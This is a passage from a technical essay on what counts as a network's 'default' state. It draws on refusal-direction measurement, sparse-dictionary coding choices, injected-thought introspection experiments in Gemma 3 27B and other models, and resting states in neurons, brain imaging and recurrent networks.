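The same problem arises when researchers measure how strongly a model's activations represent a concept. The usual procedure splits an activation vector v into a part along a direction r, which stands for the concept, and a part perpendicular to it:

v = v⊥ + αr, where α = (r · v) / |r|²

The number α is then the degree to which the concept is present. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) objects that this assumes "without justification" that the origin, the vector of all zeros, is a meaningful "default value" at which the concept is absent. The paper doubts this because networks typically show most behaviours to some degree, so the usual level is not "none", and because typical activations are often far from the origin. The massive activations in Llama 2 are an extreme case of this distance.

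They propose measuring from an explicit reference point v₀ instead:

v = v₀ + (v − v₀)⊥ + αr, where α = r · (v − v₀) / |r|²

α is now an *affine* function of v, meaning a linear function plus a constant. It is zero when v equals v₀ and generally nonzero when v is zero.

Suppose r has length 1 and represents formality, and ordinary text has a component of 12 along it. A sentence with a component of 10 has α = 10 when measured from the origin, which makes it seem strongly formal, but α = −2 when measured from ordinary text, which makes it slightly less formal than usual. A second sentence with a component of 7 scores 3 lower than the first on either scale, because v₀ cancels out of differences as k′ does in the toy model.

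Marshall and colleagues describe v₀ as a standardised degree of the behaviour, so the researcher sets it by convention. They treat refusing as the behaviour and not refusing as its absence, but say they could have chosen the opposite. Suppose v₀ is the average activation on questions a model answers, and r runs from v₀ to the average on questions it declines. Then α is 0 at the first average and 1 at the second. Moving v₀ to the second average and reversing r replaces α with 1 − α, the same substitution as u = 1 − k.

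Their argument shows that zero has no special status for a direction in the residual stream. It applies less directly to a neuron or dictionary feature that is inactive on most text, because such a component is often actually at zero, and it writes nothing when it is.

### Whether a network has one actual code

One could object that a trained network has one set of weights, so it must compute either k or u, and the attribution should use whichever it computes. On this view, the fact that one can be recoded as the other is irrelevant, just as it is irrelevant that an engineer could have wired a refrigerator lamp differently.

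The reply has some force, but in the residual stream there may be nothing to discover. Suppose an unknown name leaves the stream at v₀ and a known name adds r:

v₀ + kr = (v₀ + r) + u(−r)

The left side describes a network that adds r when it recognises a name, while the right side describes one that normally has r and subtracts it when the name is unfamiliar. For each name, the two sides give the same vector, so no measurement of the stream could distinguish them.

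However, the components that write to the stream can differ. In one network, a ReLU neuron might be active on known names and write r. In another, a bias term might write r all the time while a neuron that is active on unknown names cancels it. Silencing the neuron would make the first network treat known names as unknown, and the second treat unknown names as known. This experiment could show which code a network uses, as long as later layers don't compensate and the computation isn't spread over many neurons of both kinds.

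A network may well use both codes at once. Haiku has features for known names and features for unknown ones, so a closer toy model would be

D = a + bu − ck

where a is the score when neither group of features is active. The scores of 2 and −3 require only that a + b = 2 and a − c = −3. They fix the sum b + c at 5 and leave a undetermined. Two versions that satisfy both conditions are

D = 0.5 + 1.5u − 3.5k

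D = −0.5 + 2.5u − 2.5k

With both groups silent, the first version declines and the second answers, so they have opposite defaults in the sense that matters here.

Edits like those to Haiku might not distinguish between the two versions. If a researcher inhibits the active features by setting them to the negative of their normal value, both versions start answering about the unknown name and declining to answer about the known one. If the researcher instead activates the "unknown" feature on the known name, both versions still answer, which is also what Lindsey and colleagues saw with Jordan. Setting the active features to exactly zero would distinguish the versions, because the first would then decline both questions while the second would answer both.

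In Haiku, the direct excitation from the conversation features makes it plausible that *a* is positive but does not prove it, because other inputs and the activation threshold also matter. The state with neither group active would need to be one that occurs in ordinary use, or the result might again reflect extrapolation. Questions with no name might provide natural examples, although they would also differ from the originals in other ways.

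### Which state gets a feature

Researchers usually identify these groups with a dictionary or a transcoder, and the way it was trained affects which code they see. Ameisen and colleagues train their transcoder to reproduce the model's computation using few active features. The penalty for each feature rises with its activation and then levels off, so for strongly active features the total penalty is roughly proportional to their number.

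Suppose a layer writes one nonzero vector for known names and a different nonzero vector for unknown names, and the model recognises 80% of the names in the training text. A dictionary can reproduce the layer's output exactly with a constant plus a feature for known names, a different constant plus a feature for unknown names, or a separate feature for each kind of name and no constant. A decoder bias can supply the constant without counting as a feature, but a dictionary without a bias needs an always-active feature to supply it. The table gives the average number of active features per name.

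| Features that vary with the name | With a decoder bias | Without a decoder bias |
|---|---|---|
| Known names only | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Unknown names only | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| One for each | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In this simplified calculation, a sparse dictionary with a decoder bias tends to favour a feature for the rarer state, because that gives the lowest sparsity penalty. If the model recognised only 20% of the names, the first two rows would change places and a feature for known names would give the lowest penalty. Training the dictionary on different text could cause this switch without any change to the network.

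Without a decoder bias, separate features for known and unknown names incur the smallest penalty. The transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues describe have no such bias, and those for Haiku contain both kinds of feature. This fits the calculation, though the model may also compute the two separately. The exception is when the layer writes nothing for unknown names. A feature for known names then needs no constant and incurs a penalty of 0.8, so the dictionary's zero would match a real zero in the layer.

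Most dictionaries also forbid negative activations. *AbsTopK* (2025) argues that this works poorly for concepts with two opposite sides, such as positive and negative sentiment. A standard dictionary must either use two features that point in opposite directions or lose one side. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that this constraint can split one coherent direction into two features that are never active together. Haiku's "known" and "unknown" features might be two halves of a single familiarity scale.

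A dictionary with signed features could represent that scale with one number z, equal to 1 for a known name and −1 for an unknown one. The toy model would become D = −0.5 − 2.5z. In a graph, the known name would inhibit refusal by contributing −2.5, and the unknown name would excite it by contributing +2.5. The constant of −0.5 would favour answering only because z = 0 lies halfway between the two states.

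The evidence on signed features is mixed. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), allowing them on synthetic data cut reconstruction error by around 30–40% and improved feature recovery from essentially none to good but imperfect. On activations from real language and vision models, the same change made reconstruction worse, which conflicts with earlier results and may reflect differences in training. Madsen and colleagues cite a more general reason for caution, which is that dictionaries starting from different random values learn different features from the same network.

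Even if a dictionary has a feature for a concept, that feature can have zero activation when the concept is present. *A is for Absorption* (2024) studies cases in which a specific feature partly replaces a general one. In one toy example, the general feature had an activation of 1.00 when its property occurred alone and 0.67 when a more specific property occurred with it, although the general property was equally present both times. Ameisen and colleagues describe the extreme form, in which a feature for American cities is inactive on New York and Los Angeles. A "known name" feature could likewise be inactive on Michael Jordan because a feature specific to Jordan had absorbed its role. The graph would then show no contribution from general name recognition, even though Jordan's name is one of the most recognisable in the data.

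These effects bear most directly on Kazei's conclusion that attempting an answer is the unmarked default of Qwen3-1.7B. That conclusion rests on a dictionary with a feature for refusals but none for wrong answers. Refusals are probably rare in the text used to train such a dictionary, so the penalty alone would favour giving them a feature. A researcher could test whether the feature reflects the network or the dictionary's training by training several dictionaries on the same layer with different proportions of refusals or unfamiliar names. If the feature switched to marking the opposite state as the proportions changed, it would be evidence about the training text. If it kept marking the same state even when that state became the common one, it would be better evidence about the network.

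## A default "No" when models are asked about injected thoughts

With refusals, researchers have to choose a baseline, because a question about a familiar name is no more normal than one about an unfamiliar name. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a more natural baseline. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, they altered a model's activations, asked the model whether it noticed anything, and compared its answers with those from unaltered runs on the same text. They conclude that the model answers "No" by default and that signs of the alteration suppress this answer.

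### The injection experiment

Jack Lindsey introduced the method with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Macar and colleagues applied it mainly to Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 62 layers and publicly available transcoders. To get a vector for a concept such as bread, they gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded the residual stream at the last token, and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words. They then told the model that half the trials would contain an injection, added four times this vector to the stream at layer 37, and asked, "Do you detect an injected thought?"

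A second language model judged the replies, counting a detection if the reply coherently affirmed an injected thought, even if it named the wrong concept. Across 500 concepts, Gemma reported an average of 38.2% of the injections, and it never reported one in the unaltered runs. The rate varied widely by concept. Gemma reported the injection every time for garlic but never did for 63 other concepts.

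### Gates and evidence carriers

To find what produces the "No", Macar and colleagues first replaced the output of each later MLP layer with its average from runs without injection. Layer 45 mattered most, with detection falling from 39.0% to 24.2%. They then scored individual transcoder features by their direct effect on the answer:

score = activation × (change in the logit of "Yes" minus that of "No", per unit of activation)

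The 200 features with the most negative scores became candidate *gates*. In ordinary text, the highest-ranked candidate is active around emphatic negatives such as "oh no" and before answers that begin with "No". In the experiment, it is most active when nothing is injected. Its activity falls as the injection gets stronger, whether the researchers add the concept vector or subtract it.

A single transcoder feature can't respond this way to the injection alone, because its input rises in one direction along the vector and falls in the other. Macar and colleagues therefore looked for earlier features that become more active as the injection strengthens and whose output inhibits the gates. They found hundreds of thousands of these *evidence carriers*. Some relate to the concept, such as a feature for geological terms when the concept is granite, and others respond to interjections and informal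 transitions.

The researchers tested both groups on 100 randomly chosen concepts. In runs with an injection, they ablated the features. In runs without one, they patched in the features' values from injected runs.

| Edit | Direction of the edit | Reports of an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Gates ablated, injected run | Up | 39.5% → 10.1% |
| Gates patched, normal run | Down | 0% → at most 25.1% |
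| Carriers ablated, injected run | Down | 38.6% → 13.8% |
| Carriers patched, normal run | Up | 0% → about 10.5% |

The gate results involved at most 200 features, while the carrier results involved up to 441,000. Resetting that many features comes close to undoing the injection, so the drop in detection is unsurprising. The effect on the main gate is more informative. For six example concepts, ablating the carriers roughly doubled the gate's activity, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950, as expected if the carriers normally inhibit it.

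The 200 features that most strongly promote "Yes" had no meaningful effect in either test. The model's "Yes" therefore seems to depend more on weakening the push towards "No" than on these features.

### What "ablating" a gate meant

The feature edits that Macar and colleagues made differ from the standard kinds of ablation. Each edit added the following to the MLP layer's output:

change = (target value − current value) × the feature's output direction

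Ablating a feature meant setting it to its value in the run without injection. Gates are more active in that run, so ablation turned them up, while carriers are less active, so ablation turned them down. Turning the gates up reduced detection, so the finding is that gates hold detection back. Someone who read only that ablating the gates reduced detection could easily conclude the opposite.

Setting the gates to zero should have the opposite effect, although this is inferred from the reported results, not measured. The main gate's activity was still about 1,700–2,300 during the example injections. Zeroing the gates would remove their remaining push towards "No", so detection should rise above 39.5%. Without an injection, zeroing them would remove the whole push, and the model might report injections that never happened.

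The patching result makes this plausible, since lowering the gates only to their injected values produced false reports in up to a quarter of normal runs. But zero may be far from the values the later layers usually receive. If that made the model produce gibberish, the judge would count the output as a failure to detect, and zeroing the gates could appear to confirm the wrong account.

### The unaltered run as a baseline

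The case for a default is stronger here than for the "can't answer" circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, partly because the comparison has a natural control. Both runs use the same text, but the experimenter intervenes in only one. The other shows what the network does without intervention, which is close to the everyday meaning of "default".

The control run also provides realistic values for the edits. Lindsey and colleagues may have pushed Haiku's features below zero to restore a refusal. Macar and colleagues restored "No" by setting each gate to a value it had taken on the same prompt, though combining these values with the rest of an injected run could still cause spoofing.

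Together, the results meet most of the requirements for a driven default. The gates push towards "No" when nothing is injected, and resetting the carriers that suppress them restores that answer. Patching the gates reproduced about 64% of the natural difference in reports (25.1 of 39.5 percentage points). Che and Li obtained a much smaller share for refusals, but the comparison is uneven because they swapped a single feature rather than up to 200.

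However, the main gate's activity only weakly predicts which injections the model detects. Its correlation with detection was −0.228, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation. The carriers also suppress the gate for monuments, a concept the model never detected. Macar and colleagues suggest that the suppression is too weak in such cases.

A natural baseline also doesn't have to be neutral. "No" is the correct answer when nothing has been injected, so the control runs alone can't show whether a model says "No" until something stops it or checks its state and answers accurately. The evidence for a constant push toward "No" comes from the edits to the gates.

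The default "No" also depends on the prompt, so the 0% rate of false reports doesn't hold in general. Macar and colleagues numbered their trials from 1 to 10 and found that calling one "Trial 30" reliably led the model to report an injected thought about apples. False reports increased too when they asked only whether the model noticed anything unusual, or asked it to write a story about an AI describing its internal state.

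A comment on the LessWrong summary of *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* contrasts these gates with an attention head in Qwen3-8B that the commenter's team also calls a gate. That head is inactive by default and becomes active when a request is harmful, leading the model to refuse. The paper's gates maintain the default response, while the Qwen3-8B head triggers a departure from it, so readers can't tell from the word "gate" which response is the default.

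### Post-training and the origin of the "No"

The base version of Gemma 3 27B does not reliably answer "No". It reported an injection in 42.3% of runs without one, and about as often (39.5–41.7%) in runs with one, except at the highest strength tested. The main gate's pattern was also much weaker. However, Macar and colleagues measured it with a transcoder trained on the post-trained model, so some of the difference may arise because the transcoder fits the base model poorly.

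Tests of OLMo 3.1 32B show when the default appears, because its developers have released versions from successive stages of training. After training on example answers, the model still made many false reports of injected thoughts. The rate fell to about 0% only after *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour one over the other.

The researchers repeated this step themselves with 5,000 pairs, starting from the version trained on example answers. They measured success as the detection rate minus the false-report rate, which was +14.4 percentage points after normal DPO, +0.6 when they randomly swapped the preferred and rejected answers, and −13.5 when they trained on the preferred answers alone. The subject of the pairs mattered less, since pairs about mathematics alone gave +7.8.

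These experiments vary the post-training within one model family, which nobody has done for the refusal default. They show that preference training can produce a model that tells the two conditions apart, but not how the gates form, which Macar and colleagues say they did not identify.

The researchers also added a bias term to one of Gemma's MLP layers. They trained it on 400 concepts, with target answers that reported the concept when one was injected and denied an injection otherwise. At the best layer, the bias term raised detection of 100 new concepts by 74.7 percentage points, and the false-report rate stayed at zero.

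A constant can do this if the normal "No" has a margin. Suppose a model answers "Yes" when Y is above zero:

Y = e − 4

In this example, the model answers "Yes" when Y = e − 4 is positive, where e is the evidence of an injection. In a normal run e is 0, so Y is −4. In a typical injected run e is 3, so Y is −1 and the model misses the injection. Adding a constant of 2 raises Y to 1 in the injected run and to −2 in the normal run, so the model detects the injection and still answers "No" when there is none. A constant above 4 would make it answer "Yes" every time.

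The trained vector contains a general push towards "Yes", which is most visible in layers 33 to 36. In attribution graphs for injected runs, the vector also suppressed the main gate, and features in the last few layers became more important. If it suppresses that gate in normal runs too, something else must be keeping the answer at "No". The absence of false reports in normal runs is not an independent check on the default, because the training rewarded "No" in those runs.

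### Whether injection favours "Yes" on any question

Injection might make a model more likely to answer "Yes" whatever the question. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found this in Llama 3.1 8B. When the model was asked about an injected thought but nothing had been injected, the logit of "YES" was 3.96 below that of "NO". A strong injection at the earliest layer raised the logit of "YES" by 3.19 relative to "NO". The same injection raised it by 3.22 on factual questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999.

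After the researchers adjusted for the model's preference for "NO", accuracy was 97.3%, which looked like a success by the usual test. On average, though, the model still favoured "NO", as this injection raised the difference by 3.19, from −3.96 to −0.77. The forum post *Introspection or entropy?* describes a similar shift in open models on questions such as "Is the Earth flat?"

The 0% false-report rate in Gemma isn't evidence against this objection, because those runs contained no injection. Macar and colleagues rely on the geometry of the concept vectors. If detection depended on a single "Yes" direction, swapping the vectors' components along that direction should reverse which concepts the model detects. They tested the direction given by the average difference between concepts the model often detected and those it rarely did. For the often-detected concepts, swapping the component along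 this direction lowered detection from 66.1% to 39.0%, and swapping everything else lowered it to 44.4%, so both parts contribute to detection.

They also injected the difference between two concepts, A − B, and its reverse, B − A. If a "Yes" came only from a push along one direction, at most one of the two could produce it. For pairs of concepts that the model often detected, both versions triggered detection 23.3% of the time.

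These results count against a simple linear push towards "Yes", but a general shift could still be nonlinear. The gates are active around many kinds of negative answers, so if any strong disturbance suppresses them, the model might also become more likely to say "Yes" to unrelated questions. The most direct test would be to ask Gemma factual questions during an injection while recording the gates' activity.

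Larger models seem less prone to a general shift toward "yes". Lindsey found no increase in affirmative answers to unrelated questions in Claude Opus 4.1. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) asked Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B 20 such questions during injections and found little change on most. When asked whether humans can breathe underwater, Qwen answered "yes" in only 0.4% of trials.

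When questions resembled the experiment, however, Qwen sometimes gave false "Yes" answers. In one setting, it said that it had hands it could feel in 29% of coherent replies and that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind in 16.3%. At many layers, it was also as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that injection biases the model toward "Yes" on such prompts specifically, but at some layers the model reported its own injections more often than this bias would explain.

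Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent Introspection* that injection changed the probability of "Yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with a clear answer. On questions the model often got wrong, the change reached 25.8 points, compared with a maximum of 39.1 on questions about injection. The small changes on clear questions do not rule out a general shift towards "Yes", because such a shift could barely change the probability when a model is already certain. Raising a logit difference by 2 takes a probability of 50% to 88%, but takes one of 0.01% only to 0.07%. Lederman and Mahowald's results are more informative here because they also examined the probabilities inside the model. They found that injection mostly favoured "No" on the factual questions.

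### Evidence from other models and tasks

The same measurements offer some independent support for a late push towards "No". Lederman and Mahowald converted the residual stream at each layer into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. In trials where the models denied an injection, the ratio of "Yes" to "No" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in normal runs, and it fell again in the late layers. This fits Macar and colleagues' finding that the gates are concentrated in late layers, although Lederman and Mahowald did not trace the features responsible.

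When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" is therefore the model's default wrong guess, in the sense of being the most frequent. But in the same prompt without an injection, the probability of "apple" never rose above 0.014% at any layer.

Tasks without a yes-or-no answer avoid the objection. Hahami and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B which of ten sentences had received an injection, and it chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, July 2026) renewed the criticism of yes-or-no tests, including the one Macar and colleagues used, but limited it to small models. Five of the six models tested could still locate an injection reliably. These results show that information about an injection reaches the answer, but they don't show whether "No" is a default,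 because the models had to pick a sentence.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) let models name one of ten token positions or answer "none". They object that a transcoder only approximates the original network and that a language model may misjudge free-form replies, so they edited attention heads directly and read the answer from the logits.

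In each of three models, groups of 32 heads affect whether the model reports a position at all. The "gate-off" edit gives these heads their normal values during an injection, and it made "none" more common. Macar and colleagues call this kind of edit ablation. The "gate-on" edit does the reverse and made reports more common. From these names, a reader can at least tell which way each edit pushes the answer.

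Macar and colleagues found no individual head that mattered, and ablating whole attention layers had little effect. This may not conflict with the results of Zou and colleagues, who edited many heads together, in other models, and on a task where attention has to carry the signal from an earlier token. The Zou study supports a two-part mechanism but does not replicate the gate features in Gemma 3 27B.

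According to Zou and colleagues, *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that such results are consistent with a general ability to detect anomalies. This matters for whether the behaviour should be called introspection. The claim about a default "No" could be true either way, since an anomaly detector can also have a default answer.

The control runs in Zou and colleagues' study, in which nothing was injected, are more direct evidence about the default. Averaged over six ways of labelling the positions, Qwen3-4B correctly answered "none" in 89% of these runs, Gemma 3 12B in 88% and Llama 3.1 8B in 63%. Llama's rate was 97% when the labels were letters in alphabetical order, but only 13% when they were digits in shuffled order, where it usually reported an injection that had not taken place.

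## Resting states in brains, recurrent networks and feedforward networks

The unaltered runs in the injection experiments still contained a prompt, so they show what Gemma does without an intervention, not without input. A transformer does nothing without input, whereas an unstimulated neuron still has a state that researchers can measure directly.

### Neurons and tonic inhibition

A neuron's membrane keeps a voltage of roughly −70 millivolts between the inside of the cell and the outside. This is its *resting potential*. Input pushes the voltage up or down, and when the input stops, the voltage drifts back. A standard simplified model describes the drift as

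τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + RI

V is the voltage, I the input current, R the membrane's resistance, and τ a time constant that sets how quickly the voltage returns to rest. Without input, the voltage settles only at V_rest. For example, a neuron that rests at −70 millivolts and starts at −60 will be at about −66.3 after one time constant. The neuron therefore has a resting default in the full sense.

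Neurons can be active at rest. Some fire regularly without any input. Rods in the eye steadily release their chemical signal in the dark and release less of it in light, so anyone who assumed that no light meant no signal would get the sign of the response wrong.

The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help to select movements, are the standard example of default activity that other neurons suppress. Their output neurons fire dozens of times a second while an animal sits still, and this *tonic* (continuous) firing inhibits the centres that start movements. Just before an eye movement, normally quiet neurons in the striatum, the main input structure of the basal ganglia, fire a burst that inhibits the output neurons. The output neurons pause, which releases the movement centre from inhibition, and the eyes move. The output neurons then resume firing.

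Hikosaka and Wurtz (1985), in *Modification of saccadic eye movements by GABA-related substances*, tested this by injecting muscimol, a drug that imitates the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, among the output neurons of monkeys. The monkeys then made eye movements they could not hold back. The intact system's resting default is therefore stillness, and removing the output neurons' influence produces movement.

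In the brain, "active by default and then suppressed" describes a sequence of events. An electrode in a single output neuron would record rapid firing, a pause and a return to rapid firing. Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, computes each "can't answer" feature once per token position, so on the Michael Jordan question it did not first activate those features and then silence them. Calling them "suppressed" means that they were less active than they would have been in a run with weaker or no inhibition.

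### Rest as a baseline in brain imaging

A resting potential is easy to define for one cell, but researchers have argued for decades about whether a whole brain has a baseline. Part of the difficulty comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in the oxygen content of blood and has no absolute zero. Researchers usually subtract one condition from another:

measured effect = signal during the task − signal during the control condition

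Stark and Squire (2001), in *When Zero Is Not Zero*, tested whether lying still with nothing to do, a seemingly obvious control condition, is a suitable baseline for brain scans of memory. They scanned people who were looking at new and familiar pictures, and compared rest with several simple tasks, such as judging whether a digit was odd or even. They focused on the medial temporal lobe, a region essential for memory that includes the hippocampus, and found substantially more activity there during rest than during the simple tasks. Using rest as the baseline could therefore shrink the effect of a memory task, remove it or reverse its sign.

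Invented numbers make the arithmetic clear. Suppose the region's signal is 103 at rest and 100 during the digit task.

| Memory task | Signal | Effect against the digit task | Effect against rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 104 | +4 | +1 |
| B | 103 | +3 | 0 |
| C | 102 | +2 | −1 |

All three memory tasks activate the region when compared with the digit task. Task B appears to have no effect when compared with rest, and task C appears to inhibit the region. The difference between any two memory tasks is the same in both columns because the baseline cancels, as k′ did when one name's contribution in the toy model was subtracted from another's.

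Stark and Squire concluded that people think a good deal during rest, which makes rest a poor baseline for memory tasks. The digit task is useful because it engages this region less, but it isn't neutral either. A researcher studying how people process numbers would need a different control.

### The proposal of a default mode

Other regions become less active during almost any demanding task. An analysis of nine imaging studies with 132 participants found a consistent set of these regions, which hardly varied with the task. Sceptics argued that rest is a task too, because people lying in a scanner daydream or worry. On this view, those thoughts activate the regions, and activity falls when a task interrupts them.

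Raichle, MacLeod and colleagues (2001), in *A default mode of brain function*, tried to rule this out with a physiological definition of activation. They used positron-emission tomography (PET), which can measure blood flow and oxygen use in absolute terms, to calculate the *oxygen extraction fraction*:

OEF = oxygen used / oxygen delivered by the blood

When neurons in an area briefly become more active, blood flow rises much more than oxygen use, so the oxygen extraction fraction (OEF) falls. If an area uses 40 of every 100 units of oxygen delivered, a 30% rise in blood flow and a 5% rise in oxygen use lower its OEF from 0.40 to about 0.32. At rest, the OEF is nearly uniform across the brain, although blood flow varies almost fourfold between grey and white matter. Raichle and colleagues took the brain's average OEF as the baseline and defined an area as activated if its OEF is below that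 average and deactivated if it is above.

They then measured 13 of the regions that tasks tend to quieten, in two groups of 19 people resting with their eyes closed. None had an OEF significantly different from the average. In the first group, one midline region at the back of the brain had blood flow 37% above average, but its OEF was only 1% above. In a third group of 11 people, blood flow in the 13 regions did not change significantly when the participants opened their eyes and looked at a cross. Raichle and colleagues concluded that tasks reduce these regions' activity from a true baseline, and proposed that the brain has a "default mode" that it suspends during goal-directed behaviour. They suggested that the regions gather and evaluate information about the body and its surroundings.

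The measurements support this conclusion less consistently than the summary suggests. One frontal region had an OEF 11% below average in the first group (p = 0.004) and 13% below in the second (p = 0.02). Both differences suggest activation, but neither is significant after correction for 13 comparisons. Some visual areas had a clearly raised OEF, which counts as deactivation under the definition. Raichle and colleagues inferred that the baseline for those areas is closer to their state during rest with the eyes open, so closing the eyes does not bring the whole brain to baseline at once.

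The average OEF was 0.40 in the first group and 0.30 in the second, perhaps because they used different scanners. Dividing each region's value by the brain's own average removes this difference. It would also remove any activation that affected the whole brain equally, so the method can show that no region stands out at rest, but not that the brain as a whole is at zero.

### The dispute over the status of rest

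Morcom and Fletcher (2007), in *Does the brain have a baseline?*, argued that observations made at rest have no privileged status. Neurocritic (2007) quotes their argument at length in *RESISTING A RESTing State*. The argument depends on separating two kinds of baseline. A *physiological baseline* is a state of the tissue, such as a balance between oxygen supply and use. A *processing baseline* would be a state from which a psychologist could measure mental work. They accept that rest may have interesting physiological properties but deny that this makes it a processing baseline. We can't infer which processes are running during rest from the fact that people rest when they have nothing else to do, although this fact may make rest feel like a default.

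They also point out that Raichle's group used task experiments to explain what the resting regions do. For example, the evidence that the region at the back of the midline monitors the environment includes the finding that visual and emotional tasks activate it. Rest can hardly be a fixed reference for interpreting tasks when its own interpretation depends on task results.

The psychologist Sam Gilbert illustrated the uncertainty about rest in an interview for *The restless brain* (Jarrett, 2009). Someone in a scanner for the first time may be anxious, listening to strange noises and watching for something to appear on the screen. Gilbert's group had found that activity in part of the default network was higher when people did better on a simple reaction task, which fits watchfulness at least as well as daydreaming.

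Raichle and Snyder (2007) replied in *A default mode of brain function*. They agreed that their baseline is physiological, and said that it applies to PET and not directly to fMRI. They moved the argument from rest and tasks to *intrinsic* activity, which the brain generates itself, and *evoked* activity, which a stimulus or task produces. They estimated that communication between neurons uses 60–80% of the brain's energy, while a task adds as little as 0.5–1% to the total. Intrinsic activity is also organised. Activity in regions that work together rises and falls together even under general anaesthesia, so daydreaming can't explain all of it. In *Unrest at rest*, Buckner and Vincent (2007) also defended studying these patterns, and suggested that they may help to consolidate past experience.

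The reply makes a strong case that intrinsic activity matters, but it concedes much of the argument for treating rest as a baseline. Raichle and Snyder now attribute a default mode to every part of the brain and describe rest as only one opportunity to observe it, alongside sleep and anaesthesia. Morcom told Jarrett that the large, constant share of the brain's energy use continues during tasks, so it gives no reason to single out rest. Raichle and Snyder also mention that when activation lasts, the OEF gradually returns towards its earlier level. A region that had been active throughout a long rest could therefore appear to be at baseline, which weakens the original argument against the sceptics. Raichle's later *Two views of brain function* distinguishes more sharply between rest as a behaviour, meaning quiet repose, and physiological rest, which the brain never reaches.

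Klein (2014), in *The Brain at Rest*, questions the assumption, common to most of the debate, that activity at rest is the same as activity in the default mode network. Starting from a dilemma that Morcom and Fletcher posed, Klein proposes treating rest as a state in which long-term processes dominate. These processes may interact with the short-term changes that tasks produce, so they could still help to explain those changes.

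If a task always adds 3 to a region's activity, subtraction recovers the 3 whatever the slow processes are doing. But if the task interacts with those processes, for example by raising activity by 30%, it adds 3 when the slow level is 10 and 6 when it is 20. A researcher would then need to know the slow level to interpret the change. *Why should cognitive neuroscientists study the brain's resting state?* makes a compatible point about electrical recordings, in which ongoing activity has structure and is closely linked to the response to a stimulus. On Klein's account, rest is worth studying even if it is not a zero point for measuring everything else.

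### Fixed points in recurrent networks

Some artificial networks have resting states too. A *recurrent network* feeds its own state back into itself at every step:

hₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, xₜ)

Here h is the state and x the input. A *fixed point* under zero input is a state that the update leaves unchanged:

h* = f(h*, 0)

The network hₜ₊₁ = 0.5hₜ + 1 + xₜ has a fixed point of 2 under zero input, because 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. From a state of 0, it moves to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, approaching 2. If a pulse of input pushes it up to 10, it returns towards 2 through 6, 4 and 3. The bias term is 1, so a researcher who took that as the default would miss the effect of the feedback.

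In the version of the refusal model with separate signals for known and unknown names, D = a + bu − ck, the score with neither signal is a. Editing Haiku's features did not settle the value of a, and the replies to questions about names do not determine it. A researcher could measure it in a recurrent version of the model. If D moved halfway towards a + bu − ck at every step, the researcher could withhold the question, wait, and read off a.

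This works only if zero input means that nothing has arrived. A recurrent version of the original toy model would have a genuine resting state at D = 2, but this is where it would also settle if it had received an unknown name, so it would seem to decline by default. A version that records unfamiliarity would have a genuine resting state at −3, as if it had received a known name, and would seem to answer by default.

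Many networks also have several fixed points. The network hₜ₊₁ = tanh(2hₜ), where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, has three. Starting from 0.1, it moves to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64 and 0.85, and settles at about 0.96. Starting from −0.1, it settles at about −0.96. Zero is also a fixed point, but it is unstable, since the smallest disturbance sends the network to one of the other two.

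Either stable state could be the default. Adding a bias of 0.2 inside the tanh keeps both states but moves them to about 0.97 and −0.93. The dividing line between them moves from 0 to about −0.20, so 60% of the starting points between −1 and 1 lead to the upper state. One could call the upper state the default for that reason, but one could also choose the state that the network reaches from its usual starting point, or the one it occupies most often in use. These criteria can lead to different choices.

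Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, describe a trained network with several resting states. It received occasional positive or negative pulses on three channels and had to remember the sign of the last pulse on each. There are eight possible combinations of signs, and the network developed a stable fixed point for each. Between pulses its input was zero, and it stayed at the fixed point for the most recent signs. Its resting state therefore depended on its past input, and none of the eight was more of a default than the others.

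### Substitutes for rest in a transformer

A single pass through a transformer has no resting state to return to. The layers run in order, but depth is not equivalent to time, because each layer has its own weights and runs only once. An experimenter therefore can't run the network longer to see where the residual stream settles. Researchers who want a reference state have to use a substitute, and each substitute measures something different.

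A network's response to an all-zero input shows what its learned constants produce under one particular input encoding. In a language model without bias terms, that response is an equal probability for every token, which reflects the model's equations more than its behaviour on any text.

A start token alone is a valid input for the many models that place this special token at the beginning of every text. The probabilities that follow it reflect how training texts tended to begin. Sampling from them shows the kinds of text the model produces with no other context, much as Kwon and Zou's near-empty prompts did. However, the internal states at this token are atypical, because the first token has extreme activations and attracts attention from the rest of the text. A start token alone also lacks the conversation format that Haiku's default depends on, and some models, including the Qwen models,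 have no start token.

Average activations give the centre of a reference class. As in mean ablation, the network may never be in its average state, and its output in that state generally differs from its average output. A researcher who wants to know how often the model declines should therefore average its replies rather than its activations. For instance, when the probabilistic version of the toy model recognises 80% of the names, the average state (D = −2) gives a 12% chance of declining, but the model declines 21% of the actual questions.

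### Content-free prompts

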